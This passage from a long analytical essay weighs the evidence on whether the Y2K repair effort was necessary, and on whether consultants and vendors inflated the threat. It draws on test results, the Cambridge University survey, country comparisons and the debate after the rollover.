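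Test results from late 1999 support him on embedded systems. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, analysts projected in late 1998 and early 1999 that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, they estimated from test results that the rate was 0.001 per cent, or one chip in 100,000. The earlier projection was at least 2,000 times higher than this.

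However, a rate for all chips includes huge numbers that never use a date. At Kraft, three of 832 logic controllers were faulty, or about 0.36 per cent, which is 360 times the revised rate for chips. Given the revised rate, a worldwide collapse of equipment was very unlikely, but a factory could still have had a few faulty controllers that mattered. The Swedish reactor that shut down in a test also depended on the date, even if it should not have been designed that way.

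### The trial run in 1999

Many organisations began their fiscal year 2000 in April or July 1999, so their accounting software had to handle the year 00 months before the rollover. In his blog post *An echo of Y2K* (2009), Quiggin points out that this was well before they had finished their repairs, yet none of them had serious problems. He complains that nobody ever answered this objection.

Banks faced similar early deadlines. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls working in 1986 for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His manager worked out that the software would begin to fail on 180-day deposits 180 days before the end of 1999, then on 90-day deposits, and finally on ordinary current accounts. The bank eventually spent a fortune fixing it. In December 1999, Anderson wrote that these early dates had passed everywhere "without even a ripple".

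Quiggin turned this into a forecast. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which he took to mean that about twice as many would occur in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate of such failures in 2000 was also zero, even if everyone stopped making repairs.

That calculation gives too much certainty. If failures of critical systems were independent and the expected number in 1999 was one, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none that year, and about two would be expected in 2000. Organisations also tended to repair the systems with the earliest deadlines first, as GAO had advised federal agencies. And a new fiscal year tests accounting software but not a controller whose clock changes year only at midnight on 31 December.

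The argument is much stronger for ordinary business software. Quiggin quotes the final report of the President's Council, which cites surveys from before the rollover in which over 70 per cent of companies had already experienced Y2K faults. The public had heard about almost none of these faults, so companies could usually correct them before customers noticed. By the autumn of 1999, this was a good reason to expect few serious problems in offices in January 2000.

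### Ross Anderson's survey of Cambridge University

Anderson, a computer security researcher, at first thought Y2K might cause chaos, which was one of his reasons for buying a secluded country house with a well and a wood-fired stove in 1996. In July 1998 he told a university seminar that there was perhaps a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than 48 hours, and only a 20 per cent chance that Y2K would do the economy no measurable damage. An inventory of the university's own equipment changed his mind.

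Cambridge was a useful sample because it was many organisations in one. It had more than a hundred departments and institutes, about thirty colleges that worked much like hotels, 7,000 staff, and a yearly turnover of £300 million. Its staff treated hospital patients, operated particle accelerators and flew aircraft for aerial photography. Each department listed its systems, identified the ones it could not work without, and tested those. Where a test was impossible or risky, it asked the supplier whether the system would work.

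The departments sent in their results early in 1999. Most systems were fine, and Anderson sorted the faulty ones into five groups:

| What the fault required | Examples |
|---|---|
| Resetting the date by hand in January | Mostly personal computers, and some pH meters |
| Nothing, because users did not care about it | A 24-hour heart recorder that put the wrong date on its tape |
| A repair at the researchers' convenience | Scientific instruments that departments had built themselves |
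| A software correction, which the maker supplied in time | All the affected major equipment, such as NMR scanners |
| Replacement | Radiation counters, two door-entry systems, three burglar alarms |

Anderson concluded that none of these faults would have had a serious effect on the university even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, somebody could fit a metal one in half an hour.

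The greatest worry was the central accounting system. A project to replace it ran late, so staff patched the old one, but this left several departments with faulty software of their own. Those departments could run two copies of the software, one for orders up to mid-December and another for orders from January. They could also go back to paper; Anderson's laboratory, for example, wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month.

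On the web page that introduces his paper, Anderson puts the university's total spending at under £200,000, which was less than 0.07 per cent of one year's turnover, or about £29 per employee. The Computer Laboratory provided a small but direct test of fix on failure, because it had done little work on its large collection of machines. After the rollover, only the accounting system for its supercomputer seemed to be broken.

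Anderson published findings before 1 January 2000, which few organisations did. But the survey covered only one university and contained mistakes. One department listed two instruments of the same model on the same page, one as safe and the other as awaiting a reply from the maker. Most of the errors exaggerated the problem, because departments hoped to get new equipment, including, in one case, a microwave oven.

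A more important weakness is that Anderson says none of the faults would have been serious, but his argument covers only the equipment that the university had to replace. He sets aside the scanners and other expensive machines because their makers had already supplied corrections. The survey therefore shows that Cambridge needed to do very little itself once its suppliers had done their work, but not what would have happened if the suppliers had done nothing either, or if the electricity had failed.

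Journalists had given Anderson's warnings massive coverage in 1997 and 1998, but when he offered his reassuring results to several prominent journalists, none was interested. He also sent the paper to civil servants, who seemed worried that people might criticise their precautions as unnecessary. In mid-December 1999 the university sent a press release to more than 400 organisations, which led to four radio interviews, three of them brief and by telephone.

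The release came late, and one university's equipment would not have been a big story anyway. But American officials had a similar experience. In *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, Umpleby (2017) draws on a January 2000 conference of Y2K managers and reports that by November 1999 the US government expected very few significant disruptions anywhere. Journalists who were asked why they had not publicised this answered that good news was no news. Newspapers did print reassuring articles that autumn, as the coverage of preparations shows, but an article about completed repairs still implied that the repairs had been necessary.

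### How late starters could catch up

The best reply to the sceptics is that many countries and firms that seemed to do nothing were protected by other people's work. Thomas credits the early starters with the cheaper repair tools and with getting suppliers to correct their products. Rankin also argued, in the first week of January 2000, that countries are not independent cases, because American companies designed most of the world's software and a correction made in America often corrected the copies used in Italy too.

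Equipment makers could have the same effect. According to Umpleby, only six to eight companies made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, water networks and gas pipelines. Engineers who started early also published what they had found. A factory that started late could have used a list of faulty models to decide which controllers to check, instead of checking every one as Kraft did.

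Quiggin had two answers to this. First, if the danger really lay in vast numbers of individual devices, nobody could have relied on American results instead of checking them. Second, if relying on American results did work, Australia should have done it too. His first answer largely fails because there were few manufacturers. The second is harder to dismiss. Somebody had to find the faults first, but Australia could probably have waited without slowing the Americans down. In 1997 or 1998, it would have had to bet that the corrections would arrive in time.

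### Italy, Russia and South Korea

Umpleby writes that Italy's government appointed a Y2K coordinator only in late 1998 and left him without an office, staff or budget for several months. When he asked the main utilities about repairs, they said they had already made them. Multinational companies had been working with Italian utilities and important businesses, but apparently nobody had told the government. Guenier likewise argued that large Italian and Spanish corporations had not ignored Y2K, because for them it was a global problem.

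Both men had worked on the problem and so had reason to like this explanation. An early press report, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, describes how Motorola paid overtime for support staff who helped keep paging and radio networks in Italy running over the New Year.

Spending figures are better evidence. Thomas reproduces IDC's estimates for 1999, which the International Y2K Cooperation Center divided by the number of telephone lines as a rough guide to how much digital equipment each country had:

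| | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

By this measure, Italy spent about half as much as the United States in 1999. That is far from nothing, but the 1999 figures alone overstate Italy's relative spending, because the United States had already spent about $79 billion by the end of 1998. If Italy had spent nothing before 1999, its total per line would have been about 15 per cent of the American total. The true share was probably between 15 and 50 per cent.

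Italy is therefore a test of a later, narrower and cheaper programme. The recorded failures there were small, such as courthouse computers that got prisoners' dates wrong by a hundred years. In the invented example, a partly repaired country might have a probability of 0.5 of getting through the night without serious failures if the threat was real. Belief in the threat would fall from 50 to about 34 per cent, a much smaller drop than for a country that had repaired nothing. Italy is better evidence that the United States overspent than that Italian systems needed no repairs.

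Quiggin also claimed that only English-speaking countries had made a systematic, large-scale effort. However, the Senate committee reported in a footnote that some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per head as the United States.

The committee says only that most analysts thought Russia spent less per head than America. Guenier's explanation was that Russia and eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin reasonably objected to such explanations that countries with older computers and programs should have had more date faults. They may well have had more, but a fault does less harm in a power station that its staff can run by hand.

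Umpleby's account suggests that the automatic systems of coal, oil and gas power stations in Russia and Ukraine had Y2K faults, and that staff ran the stations manually. The nuclear stations were more worrying because engineers learned in the spring of 1999 that the reactors' monitoring systems could not handle the date, which would have meant shutting the reactors down. A reactor core stays hot for months after a shutdown and needs electricity to circulate its cooling water. The other power stations could not have supplied both the reactors and the public, so people would have been short of electricity in winter. American and European organisations helped local engineers repair the essential equipment in time.

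Russia repaired its most dangerous systems with foreign help and ran others by hand, so it is not an example of a country that did nothing and avoided serious failures. The Senate committee adds that many countries and organisations set their computers' clocks back, which avoided the rollover at almost no cost but postponed a permanent repair. This supports the view that cheap measures could prevent a crisis, although somebody still had to know which systems needed them.

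The evidence on South Korea is the weakest of the three. From late 1996 Anderson asked his contacts about other countries, and heard that Korean and Czech counterparts of British companies such as BT and Unilever were doing nothing. The British companies had similar equipment and were spending at least £100 million each. He thought either British industry was being cheated or some countries were heading for severe disruption.

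A third possibility was that the Koreans would act later and more cheaply. Motorola said it had helped its Asian suppliers find possible faults, though the report does not name the countries. Neither Thomas nor the Senate committee gives a spending figure for South Korea, so their accounts don't show how much repair work it did. Its recorded failures were real but limited. Besides the loss of heating at the rollover, a provincial court summoned 170 people to appear for trial on 4 January 1900.

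### Small firms and large organisations

In February 1999, the Senate committee reported that half of small and medium-sized businesses and more than 90 per cent of doctors' offices had not yet addressed the problem. Many of them must have done something in the remaining ten months, and some had bought software that its makers corrected, but it is unlikely that they all finished a thorough programme. The President's Council explained why so few failures were reported by saying that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. As Quiggin pointed out, this implies that fixing systems after they failed worked.

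Anderson thought that businesses were generally less fragile than people assumed. In the early 1990s, an IRA bomb in Bishopsgate destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of London firms, and some banks could not reach their data for days, but he knew of no firm that went out of business as a result. The comparison is useful but too favourable to the policy of repairing systems only after they failed, because the bombed firms could buy new machines and run the same programs on them. A date fault would have reappeared on the new machines, and might have struck the firms' suppliers on the same morning.

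Large organisations faced greater risks. The UK government reported that its Ministry of Defence had found more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical. Thirty-five per cent needed repair and 18 per cent needed major work. The report does not specify whether these percentages apply to all the vulnerable systems or only the critical ones, but even 35 per cent of the critical systems would be about 600 repairs.

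The same report gives a rare estimate of what one failure would have cost. Britain's tax authority, the Inland Revenue, spent £30 million on Y2K. If its main collection systems had failed, the government would have lost £10 million to £15 million a day in cash flow, and the cost of dealing with the failure could have reached ten times the repair bill. At that maximum of £300 million, the repairs were worth the money if they prevented a failure that was more than 10 per cent likely. The government gives no basis for its estimate, and it was defending its own programme. But a 10 per cent chance seems plausible for a large, old system that processed many dates.

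Umpleby relays figures from the January conference, in which 80 per cent of failures were insignificant, 16 per cent briefly interrupted a service and 4 per cent interrupted one significantly. These figures probably understate how serious the prevented failures would have been, because organisations had repaired their most important systems first. The remaining failures came disproportionately from systems that nobody had considered important, or from faults that testers had missed. For the same reason, the experience of a small shop that made no repairs is poor evidence of what would have happened to a bank without its extensive repairs.

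A better comparison would be between similar parts of a single organisation. A commenter called "sg", who had worked on Y2K repairs, described such a case under Quiggin's 2009 post. The commenter wrote that the one part of the organisation that refused to cooperate broke down on New Year's Day, with serious consequences for several days. The commenter did not name the organisation, so nobody can check the account.

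### What the evidence can settle

There is a good case that fix on failure suited most small organisations. Cambridge's experience, the faults that companies quietly corrected during 1999 and the uneventful January that small firms had in 2000 all support it. The policy was cheap partly because suppliers and large customers had repaired their own systems in advance.

Some important systems would also fairly clearly have failed, since they did fail when testers set their clocks forward. Even Quiggin agrees, in *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written 25 years after the rollover, that repairing critical systems in large organisations was worthwhile. The tests could not show how far such failures would have spread, but Thomas himself concedes that systems turned out to depend on each other less tightly than people had feared, which makes a general collapse unlikely even without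 the repairs.

Not all the spending was necessary, and some defenders of the work come close to saying so. Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat somewhat. Guenier wrote in 2000 that companies had perhaps spent too much, but compared the money to fire insurance, which nobody regrets buying when their house doesn't burn down. This is a fair defence of the decision to start. An insurance company would hardly cover Y2K in the late 1990s, and an expert from the electricity industry's research institute told the January conference that the industry had been fairly confident in its grid but not certain.

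The insurance argument is weaker for the later spending, because people should spend less on insurance when they learn that the risk is lower. Guenier knew of no major organisation that had scaled its project down as it learned more, yet over roughly the last year before the rollover, the expected failure rate for embedded chips fell by a factor of at least 2,000.

Nobody has established how much of the money was wasted. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, close to 2 per cent of its national income. According to Quiggin, the official account of the programme was a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits. Slate's *Was Y2K a waste* reported in 2009 that the Senate committee had avoided looking deeply into whether the American money was well spent, and that no government, private or academic body had studied the question since.

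A group of companies could have run a controlled evaluation in 1999. They could have chosen some of their systems at random, kept unrepaired copies on separate computers, let the copies run past midnight with ordinary work, and recorded which ones failed and how long each took to fix. The main weakness of the comparisons with Italy and with small firms is that those who did less also had different systems, and random selection would have removed that difference.

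## Did consultants and vendors inflate the threat?

Since nobody ran such an evaluation, people who thought the money had been wasted often looked at who had received it. Their accusation can mean three things. Sellers may have lied, by predicting failures they did not expect or condemning equipment they knew was sound. Sellers may have believed in the danger but quoted the most frightening figure from a range of honest estimates. Or buyers may have had their own reasons to overspend, whoever advised them.

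A message on the Information Security News mailing list in February 2000 made the most extreme version of the accusation. Its author called the panic "manufactured" and blamed a handful of websites and newsletters, arguing that misinformation had peaked when sales of newsletters, Y2K books and gold were falling. The timing is weak evidence that anyone planned the panic. The charge is also against sellers who frightened households, not the companies that repaired computers.

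### Who earned what

Y2K work brought Keane, a computer services company in Boston, $369.4 million in 1998, or 36.6 per cent of its revenue, Tech Monitor reported. That was about 1 per cent of what Americans spent on Y2K that year, by IDC's estimate. In the third quarter of 1999, according to Phillips, Keane's profit before merger costs fell to $19.4 million from $29.2 million a year earlier because its Y2K work was running out. Other service companies depended on Y2K much less. At Data Processing Resources in California, it never exceeded 12 per cent of revenue, the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Conversions on Schedule* reported in December 1998.

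Companies that sold repair tools often did badly. Peritus lost $26.6 million on sales of $31.5 million in 1998, according to Washington Technology's *Y2K: The Boom That Went Fizz* (1999), and its shares fell from $23.75 to 34 cents. Its competitor Seec took in less than half the revenue it had expected and said the market was smaller than people had thought. If vendors could have created demand simply by frightening customers, these two should have done better.

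Computerworld reported after the rollover that the successful service companies had never counted on Y2K work lasting for years. They used it to win customers, then sold them other projects. A company with that plan has some reason not to cheat its clients, although it still gains if they are worried enough to hire it.

Some of the most alarming forecasts came from people who expected to profit from the disaster itself. Salon's *Y2Ka-ching!* (1999) describes three people who self-published investment guides and predicted a worldwide depression. One of them, David Elliott, expected General Motors to make no cars from January to March 2000, and planned to buy options that would pay out if its shares fell. All three said they had sold most of their property or intended to. Their forecasts were wrong but probably sincere, since they were risking their own money.

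Sellers of survival supplies had a boom in 1998 and early 1999, then a bust. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported in November that many had gone out of business or had stock they could not sell.

### Forecasts from firms that sold advice

The best evidence that sellers chose frightening figures comes from a late 1997 Los Angeles Times article, *Debunking Year 2000's Computer Disaster*, which compared the forecasts. IDC had surveyed 500 companies about their spending plans and estimated the worldwide cost at about $200 billion. The press and Congress preferred to quote Gartner, whose estimate went up to $600 billion. Gartner also helped clients design repair strategies, and a stock analyst said Y2K had raised Gartner's consulting revenue by millions.

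Gartner's analysts were open about how rough the figure was, but people who quoted it rarely included their warnings. The analysts thought it had about a 70 per cent chance of being right, and one of them, Matt Hotle, warned against using it as more than a rough guide. It included equipment that companies had planned to replace anyway, and it predated the automated repair tools.

Capers Jones, the chairman of Software Productivity Research, was about to publish a book that put the total at $3.6 trillion, including $880 billion for lawsuits and for repairing the damage after the rollover. His company helped clients calculate their Y2K costs. Jones denied that this had influenced his figures and said he would be embarrassed if he turned out to be wrong.

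Forecasts of the cost of repairing the federal government's computers allow a rough check on whether the threat was inflated. Gartner forecast $30 billion, while Sally Katzen, the official who oversaw the work, expected about $5 billion. In December 1999 the Office of Management and Budget reported a cost of $8.4 billion. Gartner's forecast was more than three times that figure, and Katzen's was 40 per cent too low. Katzen had no repairs to sell, but she had a reason to reassure Congress and the public.

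None of this shows that the forecasters were lying, and one private exchange suggests that at least two of them were not. In June 1998 Jones sent a talk on contingency planning to Robert Bemer, who by then ran a Y2K software company. Bemer had no customer to impress in his reply, and he wrote, "It frightened even me." The e-mails are preserved in *Hidden, Encoded, and Encrypted Dates* (Jones and Bemer 1998).

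Experts could also exaggerate without intending to. Robert Glass's column *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, written after the rollover, points out that companies call in a well-known consultant only when a project is in serious trouble. After some years of this, the consultant expects most projects to fail and programmers to miss the Y2K deadline too. Glass was harsher about the economist Edward Yardeni, who he thought had no basis for any prediction because he had apparently never developed or maintained software.

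Some people exaggerated on purpose, for what they considered a good cause. Hotle and Jones both told the Los Angeles Times that the worst they were doing was scaring executives into taking the problem seriously. Some twenty years later, Rob England, whose job title at a software vendor had been Y2K "evangelist", told Columbia Engineering for an oral history that certain people had overhyped it. But he also said that organisations "needed panicking", because hardly any of them acted until the last couple of years before 2000, and he thought they then overspent. Thomas lists both the need to attract attention and the wish to sell equipment and services among the causes of the exaggeration.

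### Working equipment that suppliers would not certify

The clearest dishonesty came from some equipment suppliers, who forced customers to upgrade equipment that the suppliers knew had never contained a clock. They could do this because auditors wanted certificates that every critical system would keep working, and usually only the supplier could provide one. An auditor normally approves a company's accounts on the assumption that the company will stay in business, and by 1997, Thomas explains, most audit firms had written to their clients about Y2K.

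Thomas does not name these suppliers or say how common they were, but his account is still believable because he made his living in the same business and had little to gain from discrediting it. He was also irritated that companies paid very high salaries to programmers who had created many of the faults.

Some suppliers refused to certify their products out of caution rather than as a trick, since they might be sued for certifying a product wrongly but were fairly safe if they said nothing definite. The same caution may explain some of the warnings. In June 1998 the building company Bovis wrote to the owners of 870 buildings it had put up since 1984 to warn that heating, ventilation and burglar alarms might fail. The letter was useful to the owners, and it also protected Bovis from the complaint that it had kept quiet. Customers made unfounded claims too. In one dispute, where the engineer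 who wrote for SCL had acted as an expert, a customer alleged that a system was not ready for 2000, and the allegation turned out to be false.

Auditors were not entirely independent of the sellers, because large accounting firms had consulting businesses that sold Y2K services. One part of a firm could tell a company that it needed proof of readiness while another part offered to sell it help. Deloitte, where Thomas worked, needed so many consultants for General Motors in Europe alone that it hired an aircraft hangar and local hotels for them. In 1998 the Motley Fool, an investment website, drew attention to an article telling accountants that, unlike most of their clients, they could recover their own Y2K costs and make a profit.

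### Why buyers could overspend without being deceived

Quiggin did not think that sellers explained much, because the Y2K industry had done little lobbying and had mostly amplified an existing worry. He rejected the explanation economists often give for wasteful policies, that small groups lobby for a large benefit while everyone else pays a little. He thought the way organisations assign blame was more important.

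For example, suppose that repairing a system costs $100,000, and that without the repair there is a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would cost the company $2 million. The expected loss from waiting is $20,000 (0.01 × $2 million), so the company should wait. But the manager who decides may lose their job if the system fails, and will get little credit for saving $100,000. If the manager pays for the repair and nothing goes wrong, everyone can say that the repair worked. The manager therefore pays, even if no consultant has exaggerated anything.

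The risk of lawsuits gave companies another reason to spend heavily on repairs. Quiggin argued that American juries have little sympathy for a company that knowingly ignores a small risk. Jurors could easily understand the bug, and they would hear that a complete repair had been possible. A company that skipped the repairs and then had its systems fail would almost certainly have lost in court, whereas Quiggin knew of nobody who had been sued for spending too much. One lawyer, whose profession stood to gain, predicted $1 trillion of Y2K lawsuits in the United States. MIT Technology Review also suggested that fear of litigation had made the suppliers of critical products especially careful.

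He also thought the wildest predictions helped by making a complete repair programme look moderate. Officials could take a middle position and treat both sides as extremists: Gary North, who expected society to collapse, and the people who would have waited to fix systems until they failed.

Quiggin argued that English-speaking countries worried most because they feared lawsuits, which are more common there, though the reported Danish and Dutch spending does not fit this well. Earlier, the way blame fell gave managers less reason to act, because they could still leave the failure to a successor. That changed only when everybody knew about the deadline and it was close enough to fall within their own time in the job.

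David Starr, the chief information officer of Reader's Digest, told the Los Angeles Times in 1997 that he knew three colleagues who were using Y2K as an excuse to replace whole systems. Such spending could make a forecast of high costs come true, regardless of how much harm the bug would have done. Consultants encouraged it by appealing to executives instead of technical staff. In weekly letters that Starr's chief executive passed on to him, they asked whether the chief executive was ready to face his shareholders if the company crashed, and offered to analyse its software for $1.25 a line.

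Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British project expected the bug's effects to be small but did not tell his worried superiors, because he needed their support to get changes made. In AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust*, a consultant recalls that organisations that had underinvested in testing for years suddenly spent on it with no concern for cost. Some of this spending may have been overdue, but it was not part of the cost of preventing Y2K failures.

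Other companies kept control of their budgets. The California utility Pacific Gas & Electric cut its estimate from $42 million to about $30 million, partly because it found old systems that it could simply scrap.

Quiggin proposed giving somebody the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once argued against proposed saints. He doubted this would have prevented the overspending on Y2K, but thought it might have reduced it.

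### What people with nothing to sell thought

Some of the work began before there was much of a Y2K industry, so the sales campaigns of the late 1990s can't explain it. Bank of America had been correcting date faults since the 1970s, when 30-year mortgages first reached past 1999. According to a December 1996 briefing for the British Parliament, which Thomas quotes, the New York Stock Exchange had finished its project after seven years and $30 million. That project must have started around 1989, about four years before Peter de Jager published "Doomsday 2000".

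Visa had a direct interest in working card terminals and was ready to fine member banks that failed to correct theirs. US Federal Reserve Governor Edward Kelley called the repair effort huge, and by October 1998 he was cautiously optimistic that it would prevent major disruption in the United States.

The technology chiefs whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed in 1997 had to do the repairs, and many would have welcomed a smaller job. None called the problem a myth, but they thought people were exaggerating it, and few expected more than minor disruption for customers and staff. Starr predicted "a dud", and Bank of America's head of technology, whose project occupied about 1,000 employees a day, expected a "nonevent". Banks and power companies had reasons to sound confident in public, so their assurances also needed checking. Still, the technology chiefs' view fits the later evidence better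 than either the forecasts of collapse or the claim that there was nothing to repair.

Sellers' accounts of the threat also varied. In May 1998, *The Y2K Stimulus* in The Christian Science Monitor reported a long conversation with the head of a leading repair company, whose account the newspaper found sobering but also encouraging. Glass, writing after the rollover, suspected that 99 per cent of the repair money had been well spent. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Thomas's account of customers who had to replace equipment that had no clocks.

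### Peter de Jager in 1999 and afterwards

De Jager had a commercial interest in Y2K. He told Computable that he had worked for himself since 1993 as a consultant, speaker and journalist, and that Y2K had become his only work. By 1995 he was giving more than 85 lectures a year, according to TIME's *The History And The Hype*. His website carried advertising and a list of Y2K consultants, and from 1997 the American Stock Exchange traded an index named after him. But he said that he owned no shares in Y2K companies, and his first estimate of the repair cost, $50 billion to $70 billion, was far below Gartner's.

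His language could be extreme. In January 1999 TIME quoted him as saying that the world economy would stop and that people "would not have water" or power. He may have meant that this would happen if nobody did the repairs, but the printed quotation does not include that condition.

He became much more reassuring before the rollover. Chalmers reports that he had concentrated on what he called the "Iron Triangle" of finance, telecommunications and power, because society would quickly break down without them. He now thought banks would have problems but no catastrophe, and telephones would work even if the bills came late. He was less sure about electricity, but private conversations had persuaded him that the power companies were ready and sounded doubtful only because of their lawyers. By June 1999 he was also saying that most embedded systems would not fail.

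De Jager's change of mind is evidence against the claim that he said whatever would sell. It brought him criticism from people who preferred predictions of disaster, and good news was harder to place in the media. He recalled that the BBC offered to send a crew to interview him at Heathrow only if he would say that things were wrong. When the Toronto Star asked to photograph his survival supplies, he replied that he had only the food any sensible Canadian keeps for snowstorms. However, most of the repair money had already been spent, so he had less to lose by changing his message in 1999 than he would have had in 1996.

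Edward Yourdon, a software consultant and best-selling author, made a more extreme forecast and did not soften it until October 1999. Norvig quotes him predicting in March 1998 that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities would resemble Beirut, and that the US government would fail. Yourdon had moved to rural New Mexico, which suggests that he believed it.

De Jager spent the rollover on a flight from Chicago to London. Soon afterwards he told IT World Canada that nothing terrible had happened because "we did our job", and he challenged critics to say how much less money they would have spent and how much risk they would have accepted. The question was fair, but his supporting example was poor. He said seven American nuclear plants had trouble with safety monitoring, but the Senate committee had recorded their faults as minor and unrelated to safety. He conceded that he might have overstated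 his worries about other countries.

He also described hate mail and death threats. His wife had asked him to take the "Y2K" number plate off their car. In a later interview with IT World Canada, he said people still told him he had been part of a hoax, and that this affected his business, though enough clients knew what he had done. He insisted he had never been a doomsayer and that the headline "Doomsday 2000" was not his. His complaint about the headline is reasonable, but the words TIME quoted were his own. He said he would do it all again and change nothing.

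### How much a seller's warning is worth

A motive to exaggerate makes a warning less informative, but not false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vendor would warn customers 95 per cent of the time if their systems were faulty and 90 per cent of the time if they were sound. If a customer initially thought a fault was 50 per cent likely, the warning would raise that probability only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51 per cent. The warning barely changes the estimate, but it gives the customer no reason to worry less. The same reasoning applies to AI companies suspected of warning about their products to sell them.

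The customer needs evidence that does not depend on the vendor's honesty. If 80 per cent of faulty systems and 10 per cent of sound ones fail a test with the clock set forward, a failure raises the probability that a system is faulty from 50 to about 89 per cent. De Jager told Columbia Engineering that he had only wanted people to test their systems and, if he was wrong, to write an article and tear him to shreds.

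It also helped to pay for the test separately from the repair, because a tester could then report that nothing was wrong and still get paid, while a supplier hoping to sell a replacement could not. In "Y2K or Not Y2K", published in the *Los Angeles Times* in September 1999, a computer tester wrote that he had set the clocks forward on hundreds of business and government machines that year and found no failures. He admitted that people like him were making "a ton of money". Many of those machines had probably been repaired or replaced by then, so his result does not show that they had never been faulty.

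## How Y2K came to be remembered as a hoax

Some people suspected the companies that sold repairs even before the rollover, but this suspicion spread much more widely after the New Year passed quietly. Some people now called Y2K a hoax, meaning that somebody had knowingly invented the danger. Others thought the danger was real but exaggerated, or that it was serious and hard work had averted it. Later writers often treat "hoax" and "exaggerated" as the same belief, although a person can think companies overspent without thinking anybody lied.

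### The first month

Before midnight in Washington on 31 December 1999, American officials had begun denying that they had overreacted. At 9.30 p.m., Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said that the danger "was not hyped", according to Nextgov's *Was Y2K doom-and-gloom hype?* (1999). Bruce McConnell of the International Y2K Cooperation Center thought it was too early to say, because unrepaired business software might still fail over the next few weeks.

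On 2 January, the New York Times asked whether people had overstated the threat or the spending had averted a catastrophe, as Slashdot's *Apocalypse Not* noted the same day. In *When does the new millennium begin?*, a report for CNN, Karl (2000) quoted a Sydney Morning Herald writer who asked for a refund and a visitor to an online conspiracy group who wrote "We've been had". A Cuban government newspaper suggested that the scare was a capitalist plot to make people spend money on computers. By 6 January, Rankin was answering people who claimed that consultants had made up the bug.

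The story that Y2K was a hoax was complete within a week of the new year, long before anyone could have examined the evidence. At that point, a laboratory in Sheffield had only just begun to send out wrong results because of the bug.

Some businesses resented the money spent on the bug. Bozec (2000), in *Hoteliers angry over millennium bug hype*, interviewed the manager of the Lanesborough, a 95-bedroom London hotel that had spent almost £500,000, or about £5,000 a room. He called the scaremongering a con, and wanted a national investigation and lawsuits against companies that had used fear to make a profit. The manager of an eight-bedroom hotel in Scotland, who had done nothing to prepare, complained that the British government had wasted £450 million while Italy had spent £1.9 million. Three months earlier, Action 2000 had described complacent hoteliers as "foolhardy in the extreme".

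Critics often used the Italian comparison, but it was wrong. In *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, a mid-January article for Computer Weekly, Goodwin discussed a similar figure of £1.6 million. According to Gartner, this covered only the cost of running Italy's coordination office, not the billions that Italian companies and government departments had spent. But Goodwin also overstated the case for the repairs by writing that the safety systems of ten nuclear power stations had failed simultaneously. The Senate committee recorded mostly minor faults in equipment unrelated to safety.

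On 25 January 2000 the Conservative MP Andrew Robathan asked in the House of Commons whether the government had got value for money. Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, said it had. Robathan replied, "what bug?" (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 January 2000 vol 343 c143*, 2000). Beckett told him that without the repairs the Benefits Agency could not have kept paying benefits, and that the supermarkets Sainsbury and Tesco had said their operations would have collapsed.

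Two days later, Stephen Horn held his last Y2K hearing in Congress. Its official title, as catalogued under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Year 2000 computer problem* (2000), includes the question "did the world overreact, and what did we learn?" Government Executive's *House bids adieu to the Y2K problem* (2000) quotes Horn defending the spending: "Was that money well spent? Of course it was."

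### How officials answered the charge of waste

John Koskinen said in an interview on 18 January 2000 that if everyone had stopped work on the bug two years earlier, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and banks would have struggled to calculate what they owed (Office of International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). Los Angeles County had estimated that about 60 per cent of its systems would have stopped.

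He conceded that many smaller organisations had managed well with late, improvised repairs. A large bank could not have done the same, because it had millions of lines of code to correct. The federal government began coordinated work in 1995 and had not finished by mid-1999.

Koskinen also explained why some of the work looked pointless afterwards. When he took the job, people assumed that lifts were at risk, and it took about a year of testing to find out that they were not. Someone reviewing the spending in 2000 could easily have counted those tests as waste because they found nothing to repair, but they allowed everyone who started preparing later to stop worrying about lifts.

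In response to the charge that consultants had inflated the problem, he said that organisations had done much of the work with their own staff and that many suppliers had provided free corrections. He admitted that some consultants had probably sold people new equipment they did not need, but considered this a very minor part of the spending. He added that if there had been a major failure in January, no manager could have defended himself by saying how much money he had saved. That is true, but it explains equally well why managers overspent, and Quiggin used it to explain the overspending.

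Critics soon had an estimate from IDC that the United States had overspent by as much as $41 billion, judging by what other countries had spent and what had happened to them. This included $2.7 billion in pay for staff in command centres over an uneventful weekend. *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000) reported a reply from Leon Kappelman, a Y2K expert at the University of North Texas. He said that about 25 per cent of all computer projects deliver nothing, and that 25 per cent of IDC's worldwide total would be almost $71 billion, a standard by which $41 billion was less than the usual waste.

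Kappelman's arithmetic is wrong because he compared American overspending with worldwide spending. IDC put total American spending at $114 billion, so the $41 billion of overspending was 36 per cent of it, well above the share he considered normal. The $41 billion is itself only a rough estimate, because the countries IDC used for comparison had benefited from American repairs.

Hoffman and King interviewed a dozen executives and computer managers, all of whom denied that their companies had overspent. An electricity company in Minneapolis had spent $24 million, and its vice-president of finance said its public image was worth far more. He was probably right about the image, but he could not know from an uneventful night whether $12 million would have been enough.

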